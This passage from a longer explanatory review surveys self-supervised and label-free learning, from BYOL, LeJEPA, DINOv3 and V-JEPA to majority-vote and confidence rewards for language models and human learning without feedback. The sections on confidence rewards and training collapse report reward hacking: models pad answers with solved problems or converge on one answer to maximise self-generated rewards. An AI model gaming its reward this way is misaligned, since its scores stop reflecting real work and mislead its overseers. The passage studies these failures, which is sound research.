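In 2020 a method called BYOL showed that a network could learn without negatives. It uses two copies of the encoder. The student processes one view and, with the help of a predictor, tries to match the teacher's representation of the other. The gradient changes only the student and the predictor. The teacher then moves slightly towards the student:

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × student

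*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) lists a starting α of 0.998 for the video model V-JEPA. At that rate, the teacher would need about 350 steps to move halfway to a student that had stopped changing.

A small calculation shows why the predictor is important. Take the crops with features 3 and 1, let each serve as the target in turn, and give the teacher its own weight t. Without a predictor the loss is

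(3c − t)² + (c − 3t)²

The best value for c is 0.6t. As the teacher follows the student, t falls and lowers the best c again, so both weights still shrink towards zero, only more slowly. If a predictor multiplies the student's output by a weight p, the loss is lowest when p × c = 0.6t. The predictor can then supply the factor of 0.6, and the encoder's weight can stop shrinking. If all three weights start at 1 and the teacher changes slowly, they settle at 0.6.

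The loss at that point is about 2.3, although a collapsed network's loss would be zero. The method works because training never reaches the lowest loss, and this makes the method hard to analyse. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) points out that training with slow teachers and blocked gradients does not, in general, minimise any well-defined objective.

DINO, a related method, avoids collapse differently. Its student and teacher networks each assign probabilities to a long list of learned categories for each view, and the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities. The networks could collapse by always favoring the same category or by always giving every category the same probability. DINO prevents one category from always winning by subtracting each category's average score from the teacher's scores, and it prevents equal probabilities by exaggerating the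 differences between those scores.

These methods work well but need carefully chosen settings. Garrido and colleagues stopped training V-JEPA before the step size became small enough to cause a partial collapse.

### Penalties on variance and covariance

Another approach is to add the missing requirement to the loss. VICReg, published in 2022, penalizes any number in the representation that varies too little across a batch, which rules out a constant. It also penalizes pairs of numbers that rise and fall together, which discourages copies of the same feature. VICReg needs neither negatives nor a teacher.

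However, variance and covariance don't fully describe a distribution. Suppose a representation has two numbers. The first follows a standard Gaussian distribution, and the second equals the first or its negative, with equal probability. Both have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0, so VICReg's variance and covariance terms don't penalize this representation. But its points all lie on two lines that form an X, and the rest of the plane is empty.

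*The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (Arnez and Gomez-Villa, 2026) describes the weakness in terms of entropy, which here measures how widely the representations spread. VICReg's penalties raise an upper limit on the entropy, which doesn't guarantee that the entropy itself rises. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how often this harms real networks.

### LeJEPA's test from random directions

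LeJEPA pushes the whole distribution of representations towards a Gaussian that is equally wide in every direction. Comparing distributions directly is difficult when each representation has hundreds of numbers, so Balestriero and LeCun use a theorem that two distributions are identical if their projections onto every line match.

At each training step, the method draws random directions and projects the batch onto each one, which turns every representation into a single number x. It then compares these numbers with a standard Gaussian, using the averages of cos(tx) and sin(tx) over the batch. For a standard Gaussian these averages are e^(−t²/2) and 0. The penalty for one direction is

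∫ [(average of cos(tx) − e^(−t²/2))² + (average of sin(tx))²] e^(−t²/2) dt

The penalty is 0 for a perfect Gaussian and about 0.41 in every direction for a network that gives every image a representation of zero. The X-shaped distribution looks Gaussian along either axis, but when its points are projected onto a line at 45 degrees to the axes, half of them land exactly on zero, and the penalty is about 0.05. Balestriero and LeCun hid an X shape in two dimensions of a 512-dimensional cloud of points, and their method found and removed it using 16 new random directions at each step.

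The full objective averages this penalty over the chosen directions and adds it to the prediction loss:

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × Gaussian penalty

In the standard setup, the software cuts two large and six small crops from each picture. The prediction loss is the average squared distance between each crop's representation and the mean representation of the two large crops. The method uses no teacher, predictor or blocked gradient, and the only weight to choose is λ, which Balestriero and LeCun recommend setting to 0.05. The representations cannot collapse if the Gaussian penalty reaches zero, though training on real data only approaches this.

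Besides preventing collapse, the Gaussian target limits the worst-case uncertainty when the features are used for a new task. Suppose a readout has to learn one coefficient for each of two features from a few noisy labels. The uncertainty in a coefficient is proportional to 1 divided by the variance of its feature. If both variances are 1, the total uncertainty is 1 + 1 = 2 units. If the same total variance is split into 1.9 and 0.1, the uncertainty is about 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 units. Equal variances are therefore the safest choice when the task isn't known in advance. Balestriero and LeCun proved that, for two common kinds of nonlinear readout, the Gaussian is also the best shape. These results are about the worst case, and an engineer who knew the task could do better by giving more variance to the features the task needs. The proof that LeJEPA can recover the causes of the data is separate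 and relies on stronger assumptions.

### What LeJEPA achieves

LeJEPA reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a large vision transformer, using a frozen encoder and a linear readout. That score is respectable but not leading. A shortened training run of DINOv3, described below, reached 87.2%, although it used a far larger image dataset.

LeJEPA's main advantage is reliability. Balestriero and LeCun used it to train about 50 network designs from eight families on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adjusting only the step size and one other standard setting. None collapsed, and a linear readout scored between 91.5% and 95% on each. Balestriero and LeCun also trained small networks directly on galaxy images. These classified galaxies better than DINOv2 and DINOv3 models trained on ordinary photographs, which suggests that a specialised field may benefit from training on its own unlabelled data.

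*LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) applied the same objective to video. During training, the encoder processes only a random 5% of the patches in each clip. This saves computation and also improved ImageNet accuracy, from 33.9% with every patch to 47.6%. When trained on the same data for the same number of passes, the method roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of V-JEPA 2, Meta's video model, while using 5.6 to 20.8 times less computation.

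When Kuhn and colleagues gave each method the same amount of computation, LeVJEPA scored 61.0% on ImageNet, compared with 51.6% for V-JEPA 2. But on Something-Something v2, a test of recognising movements in short clips, it scored 40.4%, below V-JEPA 2's 42.5%. A random sample of patches may often miss the matching points in successive frames that show how something moved.

### LeWorldModel: predicting the effects of actions

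Maes and colleagues used the Gaussian penalty to train a small world model, which predicts how a scene will change after an action. The encoder compresses each video frame into 192 numbers, and the predictor uses these numbers and an action to estimate the representation of the next frame. The loss is the squared prediction error plus 0.1 times the Gaussian penalty. The closest earlier method, PLDM, has a seven-part loss based on VICReg, with six weights to tune.

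To plan without rewards or labels, the software encodes the current frame and a picture of the goal. It tries many sequences of actions in the predictor to find one that ends close to the goal's representation. It then carries out the beginning of the best sequence and plans again from the new frame.

LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and takes a few hours to train on one graphics processor. It planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a model built on a frozen DINOv2 encoder. On Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a block into position, its success rate was 18% higher than PLDM's and also higher than DINO-WM's.

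The method did worse than both on Two-Room, the simplest task, in which a dot moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect the Gaussian penalty caused this, because very few things in the scene can vary, while the penalty pushes the representations to spread out in all 192 dimensions. The method also plans only a short way ahead, and its training data must cover the relevant situations and record the actions.

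The team also measured the model's prediction error, or "surprise", when something odd happened in a video. The error rose sharply when an object jumped to a new place. It rose much less when an object changed colour, and that increase was not statistically significant.

### DINOv3 and the loss of local detail

Meta's DINOv3 (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known system trained on images with a slow teacher. It has 6.7 billion parameters and learned mainly from 1.689 billion images. One part of its loss compares the student's and teacher's representations of whole crops, as in DINO. Another trains the student to predict the teacher's features for hidden patches, and a small extra term spreads out the representations within each batch.

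Systems built on a frozen DINOv3 encoder achieved state-of-the-art results in finding objects and in dividing scenes into labelled regions. On ADE20k, a standard test of dividing scenes, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 63.0%.

The model partially collapsed during training. Its accuracy at classifying whole images kept rising, but after about 200,000 steps its performance at dividing images into regions began to decline, eventually falling below its early level. The features of individual patches were becoming more like the representation of the whole image, so they carried less information about what was in each place.

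The remedy, called Gram anchoring, uses a copy of the teacher saved before the damage. For each pair of patches in an image, the loss penalises differences between their current similarity and their similarity in the earlier teacher. The features themselves can still change without penalty if these similarities stay the same, as they do when all the features are rotated together. The team added this loss after a million steps, and performance on local tasks improved markedly within another 10,000.

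Later work suggests the problem is only partly solved. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (October 2026) found that the effects of Gram anchoring depend on model size and on which earlier network supplies the similarities.

The same paper points out that preserving the similarities within one image does not ensure that an object's features stay the same across views. *CODI* (2026) describes a different training method. In a comparison on a small network trained from scratch, it beat Gram anchoring at dividing images into regions by 2.9 percentage points of overlap. Video models have a similar weakness. *Human-JEPA* (2026) reports that further training of a video JEPA on specialised data destroyed its local features as the teacher's targets drifted. Tying those targets to the original network prevented the damage.

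### V-JEPA 2: from web video to a robot arm

V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video, which come from a slowly updated teacher network. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with a billion parameters on more than a million hours of video, plus images from ImageNet. With a readout trained on labels, it correctly classified 77.3% of clips in Something-Something v2. DINOv2, which learned from still images, scored 50.7%.

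For robot control, the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. They call this video unlabelled because they used no rewards, task descriptions or records of success. But the data included the position of the arm and gripper in every frame, and the team calculated each action from the change in position. A person also operated the arm during filming.

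Planning works much as it does in LeWorldModel, with a picture as the goal. Assran and colleagues tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, and ran ten trials per task in each laboratory. The table compares its average success rates with those of Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot actions.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
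| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a held cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move a held box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan each action. Cosmos, a video generator the team adapted for the same purpose, took four minutes and was less successful on most tasks. This supports LeCun's argument that predicting features is more efficient than generating pictures.

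The system still needed a lot of human help. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal. The team also tried several camera positions until one worked, because the model had to infer the directions of movement from the image.

### Testing V-JEPA's intuitive physics

Garrido and colleagues tested whether the original V-JEPA had learned basic facts about objects, using a method from research on infants. Infants tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The researchers showed V-JEPA pairs of closely matched videos, one possible and one impossible. Throughout each video, the model predicted the features of the coming frames, and the researchers measured how far these predictions were from the features of the actual frames. They scored a pair as correct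 if the impossible video had the higher average error. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

V-JEPA was correct on 98% of pairs in IntPhys, a set of simulated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, which is also simulated, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real video. Untrained networks of the same design mostly scored close to chance. A model that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video, all released by 2024, did only slightly better than the untrained networks.

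The results varied widely by physical principle. A smaller V-JEPA scored 98% on GRASP's test of whether objects need support, and about 86% on IntPhys's test of whether objects continue to exist when hidden. It was not significantly better than an untrained network at judging whether solid objects can pass through each other, or what happens when they collide. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions were rare in the training videos, or that a learner may have to handle objects to understand them.

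After training on only 128 hours of unique video, the model still scored above 70% on every principle in IntPhys, but it went through those videos repeatedly, for the equivalent of 30 years of viewing. The researchers conclude that a system can acquire some intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects. That conclusion is reasonable for machines, but it does not show that infants learn the same way, and the researchers themselves suggest training on video that resembles what infants see.

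### How much these models depend on labels

V-JEPA 2's encoder learned without labels, but its score of 77.3% also depends on a readout, a four-layer network trained on the benchmark's roughly 168,000 labelled clips. Such a readout can learn a lot itself, so the score doesn't show how directly the encoder represents each kind of movement.

A fairer measure is to compare the same kind of readout on a trained encoder and an untrained one. Kuhn and colleagues trained a very small encoder for 12 hours on eight videos of people walking through cities. Readouts trained on ImageNet labels reached 8.9% accuracy with the encoder before this training and 25.2% after it. Both readouts used the labels, so the improvement came from the unlabelled video.

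A test that asks for names also needs some labels, because nothing in a silent video of a dog shows that English speakers call it a "dog". Tests that don't ask for names can do without a labelled readout, as the robot planning and physics experiments show.

Labels also influence training indirectly, when engineers use them to choose between designs or select training data. Assran and colleagues judged their design choices by average accuracy on six labelled tasks. Siméoni and colleagues chose a schedule that let them keep training for as long as performance on such tasks improved, and they added ImageNet's hand-sorted photographs to their training data. Kuhn and colleagues used a subset of videos balanced across action classes, which requires knowing the classes. Other choices of training data can also introduce human judgements.

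In the physics study, the researchers picked the number of past frames V-JEPA could use for each principle that gave the best score. This makes its best scores on GRASP and InfLevel somewhat optimistic, although they did the same for every model, and V-JEPA still did better than chance with one fixed number. On IntPhys, they avoided this choice by taking the lowest error across all the numbers of frames.

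Choosing designs in this way gives a model very little information about individual answers. Picking the best of 1,000 versions conveys at most about 10 bits, far too few to store the labels of thousands of images. The claim that these encoders learned their features from unlabelled data is therefore fairly well supported. There is much less evidence that engineers could have developed them without labels. DINOv3's classification accuracy kept rising while its local features got worse, so a team that tested only classification could easily have missed the decline.

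LeJEPA may reduce this dependence. When Balestriero and LeCun ranked trained models by their loss, the ranking had a correlation of about 85% with the ranking by labelled accuracy, and nearly 99% after an adjustment for the value of λ. This is a large improvement on the disentanglement experiments of Locatello and colleagues, who found no reliable way to recognise a good model without labels. However, Balestriero and LeCun used labelled results to find the best adjustment, and they measured the correlation on image classification, where the usual crops and colour changes are known to work well. If a hospital chose views that taught the network to ignore small bright spots, the loss could fall steadily while the network got worse at detecting the calcium deposits that can be an early sign of cancer.

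## Learning from one's own guesses

A model that predicts learned features produces its own targets, but every target still depends on a real picture or video frame. In self-training, the model's own answers become the labels, which researchers call pseudo-labels. Suppose a classifier has learned from a few hundred labelled mammograms. It estimates the probability of a tumour in each of thousands of unlabelled ones. The software labels a mammogram "tumour" if the estimate is above 0.95 and "no tumour" if it is below 0.05, and leaves out the rest. It then trains the classifier on these labels as if a radiologist had supplied them, and repeats the process with the updated classifier.

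The classifier learns from its own estimate only because the estimate is rounded. As in next-word prediction, the slope for the classifier's score is the predicted probability minus the target. If the target were the unrounded estimate of 0.96, the slope would be 0.96 − 0.96 = 0 and the classifier would not change. Rounding the target up to 1 makes the slope −0.04, which pushes the classifier towards greater certainty whether or not the patient has a tumour.

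Self-training can still improve a classifier, because updating it on one image changes how it classifies others. It may learn about distorted tissue from large tumours it already recognises, which then helps it find smaller ones. This works only if similar images usually belong to the same class. Bröker and colleagues point out that unlabelled data can also make a classifier worse, and that researchers probably under-report such cases. They add that much of the method's success may come from removing difficult examples from the unlabelled data beforehand.

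### When a majority vote helps

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question several times and take the most common answer as the label. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five samples is independently right with probability 0.6. The vote is right if at least three samples are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

The vote is therefore right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single sample. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 32% of the time. Suppose training then makes every sample as reliable as the vote was. Repeating this procedure would strengthen correct tendencies and errors alike. Over the next two rounds, the vote's accuracy would rise from 68% to 81% and then 95% in the first case, and fall from 32% to 19% and then 5% in the second.

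*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the vote's chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, assuming each sample is independently right more than half the time. This assumption must hold for each question, not just on average. If a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the other half, its average is 60%. Voting raises accuracy on the easy half to 99% but lowers it on the hard half to 16%, so the average falls to 58%.

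The votes also don't show which questions the model usually gets right. Votes are nearly unanimous whether the model gives the right answer 90% of the time or the same wrong answer 90% of the time. When a question has many possible answers, though, the right one can win with only 30% of the votes if the model's mistakes are scattered.

### Practice without feedback in people

Bröker and colleagues argue that people also learn from their own predictions when nobody corrects them. Whether practice helps therefore depends on how well a person's existing representation fits the task. For example, someone who tells sheep from goats by their woolliness will call a woolly goat a sheep and become surer of the rule. Looking instead at the tail, which goats hold up and sheep cannot lift, would make that person surer of a much better rule.

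Bröker, Love and Dayan tested this idea in a 2022 experiment on category learning. The items had a conspicuous feature that was irrelevant to their category and subtler features that determined it. People began by sorting on the conspicuous feature, and feedback gradually drew their attention to the others. The experimenters stopped the feedback at different stages. Further practice without feedback could help or hurt, depending on whether a person's representation of the items had come to fit the task.

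The review describes a similar result for motor skills. Performance deteriorated when experimenters withdrew feedback early, while people were still making large errors, but people maintained the skill or improved when feedback was withdrawn later. In a study of language, hearing regular plural nouns without correction made younger children worse at irregular plurals, which they had not yet mastered, but made older children better at them. Simpler category experiments fit the same pattern, with people learning categories equally well with or without feedback when the members of each category varied little, but needing feedback when they varied widely.

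This account explains many results that had seemed to conflict, but much of the evidence for it is indirect. Most of the studies did not measure people's representations, so Bröker and colleagues usually infer a good fit from how easy a task was. That comes close to saying that practice without feedback helps people who are already doing well. The 2022 experiment is stronger evidence because it changed how well the same task fitted people's representations.

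Some findings are also harder to reconcile with this account. One meta-analysis found that people learned roughly as much from tests without feedback as from tests with it. In rodents, exposure without rewards helps more when the stimuli are hard to tell apart, the opposite of the human pattern. Bröker and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention because they know they are in an experiment, which explains this difference.

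Radiologists get regular feedback during training, but afterwards they often don't find out whether a diagnosis was right. Research on expertise does not support the idea that they keep improving through practice alone. Bröker told Carnegie Mellon University that the usual view of unsupervised learning in both cognitive science and machine learning is "too optimistic".

### Rewarding a language model for agreeing with itself

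In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned the majority vote into a reward for reinforcement learning. Their model attempted each problem 64 times, and the most common final answer became the label. Attempts that matched this label got a reward of 1, and the rest got 0. They trained the model on the test questions, without the answers.

Training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set. Single attempts by the trained model were more accurate than the original model's vote over 64 attempts. Training on one benchmark also improved scores on the others, so the model had not merely memorised its most popular answers.

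The method worked less well when the model had less relevant knowledge. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, its accuracy rose by 45 percentage points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

Some of the gain on easy problems probably had little to do with mathematics, as the smaller model may partly have learned to write shorter responses and state an answer. Before training, it solved 26% of the easiest problems but 36% of those at the middle level. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072, and training cut that average to 624.

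### How wrong votes can still teach

At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote was right on only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to how scattered the wrong answers were. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 17 give the same wrong answer, 5 give the right one and 78 give various other wrong answers. The vote picks the wrong label, but the 78 attempts still correctly earn a reward of 0.

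This can't be the whole explanation, because the other 22 attempts matter most. Training makes the popular wrong answer more likely and the right answer less likely, so the model gets worse on this problem, and any improvement has to come from other problems.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured this effect. Each update combines the gradients from many problems, and in their experiments a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, while whatever the problems have in common adds up. Suppose each reward is independently wrong with probability ε. The expected update is then

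(1 − 2ε) × the update from correct rewards

With ε = 0.3, the update is 0.4 times as large but points the same way. Errors that share a pattern do not cancel. Wilson and colleagues compared random and patterned errors using a measure of alignment that is 1 when an update points in the correct direction. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the alignment at about 1. Flipping the same share by a fixed rule, which penalised long correct answers and rewarded short wrong ones, reduced it to 0.29.

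In all five models studied, the errors of majority votes behaved like random errors. At the start of one training run, the majority vote was wrong on 66 of 134 difficult problems kept out of training. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66.

Training on true answers was still better. After the same 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards, and to 84.5% with true answers. These training runs used only one model, from the Qwen family, whose models can improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness. Part of the reported success of label-free training may therefore be specific to these models.

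### Rewarding confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced the vote with a measure of the model's confidence. Their method, Intuitor, looks at the probabilities p that the model gives to all V tokens in its vocabulary and computes

confidence = −(1/V) × [ln(V × p₁) + ln(V × p₂) + … ]

It then averages this number over every token in the response. With three possible words, equal probabilities give a confidence of 0. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give 0.07, and probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.93. The formula does not depend on which word is correct.

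Zhao and colleagues used Intuitor to train Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for training on true answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on true answers to the mathematics problems lowered it slightly, to 8.5%. They attribute the difference to Intuitor's reward, which depends on every step of a response rather than only the final answer. Models trained with Intuitor often wrote out their reasoning before the code.

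The team also tried measuring confidence with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model being trained had learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen in their runs when they measured confidence with the current version of the model being trained, but in later experiments with longer training, that method degraded too.

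### Choosing labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, choose labels for a whole dataset at once. Their method looks for a set of labels in which a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. The score is

U = α × P − I

Here P is the sum of the log probabilities of the labels, each predicted from the rest. I is the number of logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between P and I. Without I, the search could give every example the same label, which would make each one easy to predict. The search starts with a few randomly labeled examples, usually eight. It then labels or relabels one example at a time, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on.

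A model could label the claims 7 + 5 = 12, 7 + 5 = 13, 9 + 4 = 13 and 9 + 4 = 14 as true, false, true and false. Each label is then predictable from the others, because they all follow the rules of arithmetic. Reversing all four labels produces no contradiction either, since the two answers to each sum still get different labels. The pretrained model can pick the correct labelling because it has learned from human writing how people use the words "true" and "false", so the method relies heavily on that writing even though it adds no labels for the task.

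Wen and colleagues tested three kinds of judgement: whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct (GSM8K), whether a claim about a common misconception is true (TruthfulQA), and which of two replies is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). The table compares these results with Zhao and colleagues' experiments on MATH-500, which included a version of the majority vote.

| Source of the training signal | Model | Test | Accuracy without labels | Accuracy with labels |
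|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (Zhao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| Confidence (Zhao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| Consistent labels (Wen and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Consistent labels (Wen and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 70B | TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Consistent labels (Wen and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 70B | Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% |

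On Alpaca, the method is compared with one person's judgement per example, so the labels it replaced were unreliable. The method had a larger advantage over people at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on conversation and safety but worse on mathematics and programming, where the team suspects the human labels were more accurate. A reward model from Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants, so the comparison does not directly measure how well they served people.

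*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes a theory of why such methods work. If a pretrained model assigns a high probability to a set of labels as a whole, the set has a short description given that model. Choosing those labels is therefore a way of preferring short descriptions, which also helps in supervised learning. The paper describes the whole training process as semi-supervised.

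The method fails when nothing prompts the model to use the right concept. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The model did no better than chance, as they expected, because nothing in the poems or the question indicated what this reader liked.

A more worrying failure occurs when the model finds a concept other than the intended one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several label-free methods on political statements. When the researchers asked whether the statements were factually correct, the labels from all but one method matched the speakers' political leaning better than they matched the facts. Such labels could be highly consistent with one another and still track the wrong concept, much as mammograms can fall into neat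 groups by scanner.

### Why long training collapses

Label-free reinforcement learning often works at first and then fails. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority votes on about 17,000 competition problems. Accuracy on other problems at first rose as fast as it did in training with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward kept rising. By the end, the model responded to every problem with almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer.

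A model that always gives the same answer is guaranteed a unanimous vote, and so the highest possible reward. The same weakness lets a feature-predicting network collapse to a constant representation. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model had to calculate the amount of sucrose in a solution and the top speed of a wheel. Its written reasoning reached the right result each time, but it gave 0 as the final answer to both.

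*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five such rewards on a small Qwen model, including majority voting and Intuitor's measure of confidence. All five produced early gains followed by a decline. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Better settings delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps but did not prevent it.

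When He and colleagues trained the model on one problem at a time, it became more confident in its initial answer in 22 of 25 cases, whether that answer was right or wrong. Over 600 steps of majority-vote training, the model was stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why more problems can make things worse. In this model, each problem has two possible answers, and the preference between them is

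z = u + λv

Here u is specific to the problem, v is a tendency shared by all the problems, such as a bias toward the answer 0, and λ is the strength of the shared part. With N problems, each u receives only 1/N of the training, while v receives a contribution from every problem. While the model's confidence is low on most problems, a slight bias in v shifts all the votes, and the shifted votes increase the bias. The bias stops growing once the model reaches about 79% confidence in its answers. With more problems, the model takes longer to reach that level, so the bias grows for longer.

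In Ding's simulations, with three samples per vote, collapse begins when λ² × N × G reaches about 2.6, where N is the number of problems and G is larger when the model starts out less confident. If the model starts 60% sure of each answer, G is about 0.7, so the threshold is about 370 problems with λ = 0.1 and about 90 with λ = 0.2. In a small transformer, removing the shared tendency prevented collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. But predictions based on the network's initial state underestimated how often it would collapse, so engineers can't yet use the theory to calculate how many problems are safe.

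Wilson and colleagues recommend training on fresh and varied problems so that errors cancel, which seems to conflict with the finding that small sets are safer. But their runs lasted only 20 steps, and even in that time errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Errors that are nearly independent at first may come to share a direction over hundreds of steps. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) notes that researchers still lack a formal account of when a model's own labels are reliable.

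### What an external check adds

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, and seven attempts reach the same wrong answer while one is right. A majority vote rewards the seven wrong attempts, while an answer key rewards the correct one and lets the model learn from a success it could not have identified by counting. If all eight attempts are wrong, the key gives each a reward of 0, which doesn't reveal the right answer. The model would need a worked solution or a lucky later attempt to find it, but the key still avoids rewarding a wrong answer just because the attempts agree on it.

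By this standard, predicting hidden words is very different from self-training, although both use no labels. The hidden word comes from text that someone wrote, so a confident prediction can be shown to be wrong. For this reason, He and colleagues class rewards based on unlabelled text as external, along with rewards from programs that run code or check proofs.

A weaker check is whether the model gives the same answer under different conditions. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes votes on a problem and on a rephrased version of it. Its voting accuracy stayed stable where that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply, probably because some mistakes depend on the wording. A mistake that the model consistently makes on both versions would still win both votes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses an outside tool, whose result can overturn a popular wrong answer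 before training reinforces it.

A model can also check its own work when checking is easier than finding the answer. In a study by He and colleagues, the puzzle was to combine given numbers to reach a target. The right combination takes some searching to find but only arithmetic to check. A small model that judged its own solutions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%, without the usual collapse. This model had already been trained to follow instructions. The version without that training succeeded with only one of two wordings of the request to check.

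An external check doesn't have to cover every example. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training, which would keep most of the early gain. Even a small set of mammograms with known answers would require biopsies or years of follow-up. Running the classifier again on the same images would show how consistent it was, but not how many cancers it had missed.

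## What people learn without a teacher

Adults who practise without feedback get mixed results because they learn from their own guesses, right or wrong. Learning from mere exposure involves no answers or rewards. The learner just sees or hears something, and psychologists later test whether they learned anything. Animals, adults and young babies all learn this way. It is harder to say how much babies learn unaided, because other people help them, they choose what to look at, and evolution has already shaped their brains.

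### Rats in a maze and letters in a string

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put three groups of rats through a maze once a day. The first group always found food at the end, the second never did, and the third found it only from day 11 onward. Once the food appeared, the third group performed as well as the first and even surpassed it (Ormrod, 2008). If rats learned only from rewards, the third group should have started almost from scratch on day 11.

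These rats had learned the layout while wandering, but had no reason to take the shortest route until there was food at the end. The result resembles pretraining followed by a readout trained on a few labels. Both groups without food still improved somewhat, though, perhaps because getting out of the maze was itself a reward.

In 1967 Arthur Reber tested people with strings of letters from an artificial grammar, a set of rules for which letters can follow which. Suppose every string must start with M or V, continue with one or more Ts, and end with X. MTX and VTTX are grammatical, but MXT is not. In experiments like Reber's, people typically memorise grammatical strings without being told that there are rules. The experimenter then tells them that rules exist, but not what the rules are, and asks which new strings obey them. People usually get about 65% right, compared with 50% for guessing,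 and often can't explain their choices. Love cites this as evidence that people can pick up complex rules without being aware of it.

Perruchet and Pacteau proposed a simpler explanation in *Synthetic grammar learning*. In the example above, MXT contains the pairs MX and XT, which never occur in a grammatical string. Someone who had noticed which pairs were common could reject it without knowing the grammar. In one experiment, people who had studied only a list of letter pairs judged new strings as accurately as people who had studied whole strings. Perruchet and Pacteau also argued that this knowledge of pairs is conscious. They dispute what people learn from the strings, but the finding that people learn something useful without labels still stands.

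### Two minutes of nonsense speech

Babies face a similar problem with speech, which has no reliable gaps between words. Aslin (2017), in *Statistical learning*, points out that "Where are you?" can sound like one word and "cookie" like two. A listener might instead use the transitional probability from one syllable to the next:

P(Y follows X) = frequency of XY / frequency of X

In "pretty baby", this probability is fairly high from "pre" to "ty". It is lower from "ty" to "ba", because many different words can follow "pretty".

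In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport tested whether eight-month-olds use this information. A speech synthesiser repeated four made-up three-syllable words in random order, in a monotone and without pauses, as in "bidakupadotigolabubidaku". The stream contained 180 words and lasted two minutes. Within a word, each syllable followed the previous one with a probability of 1. At the end of a word, any of the other three words could come next, so the probability fell to 1/3.

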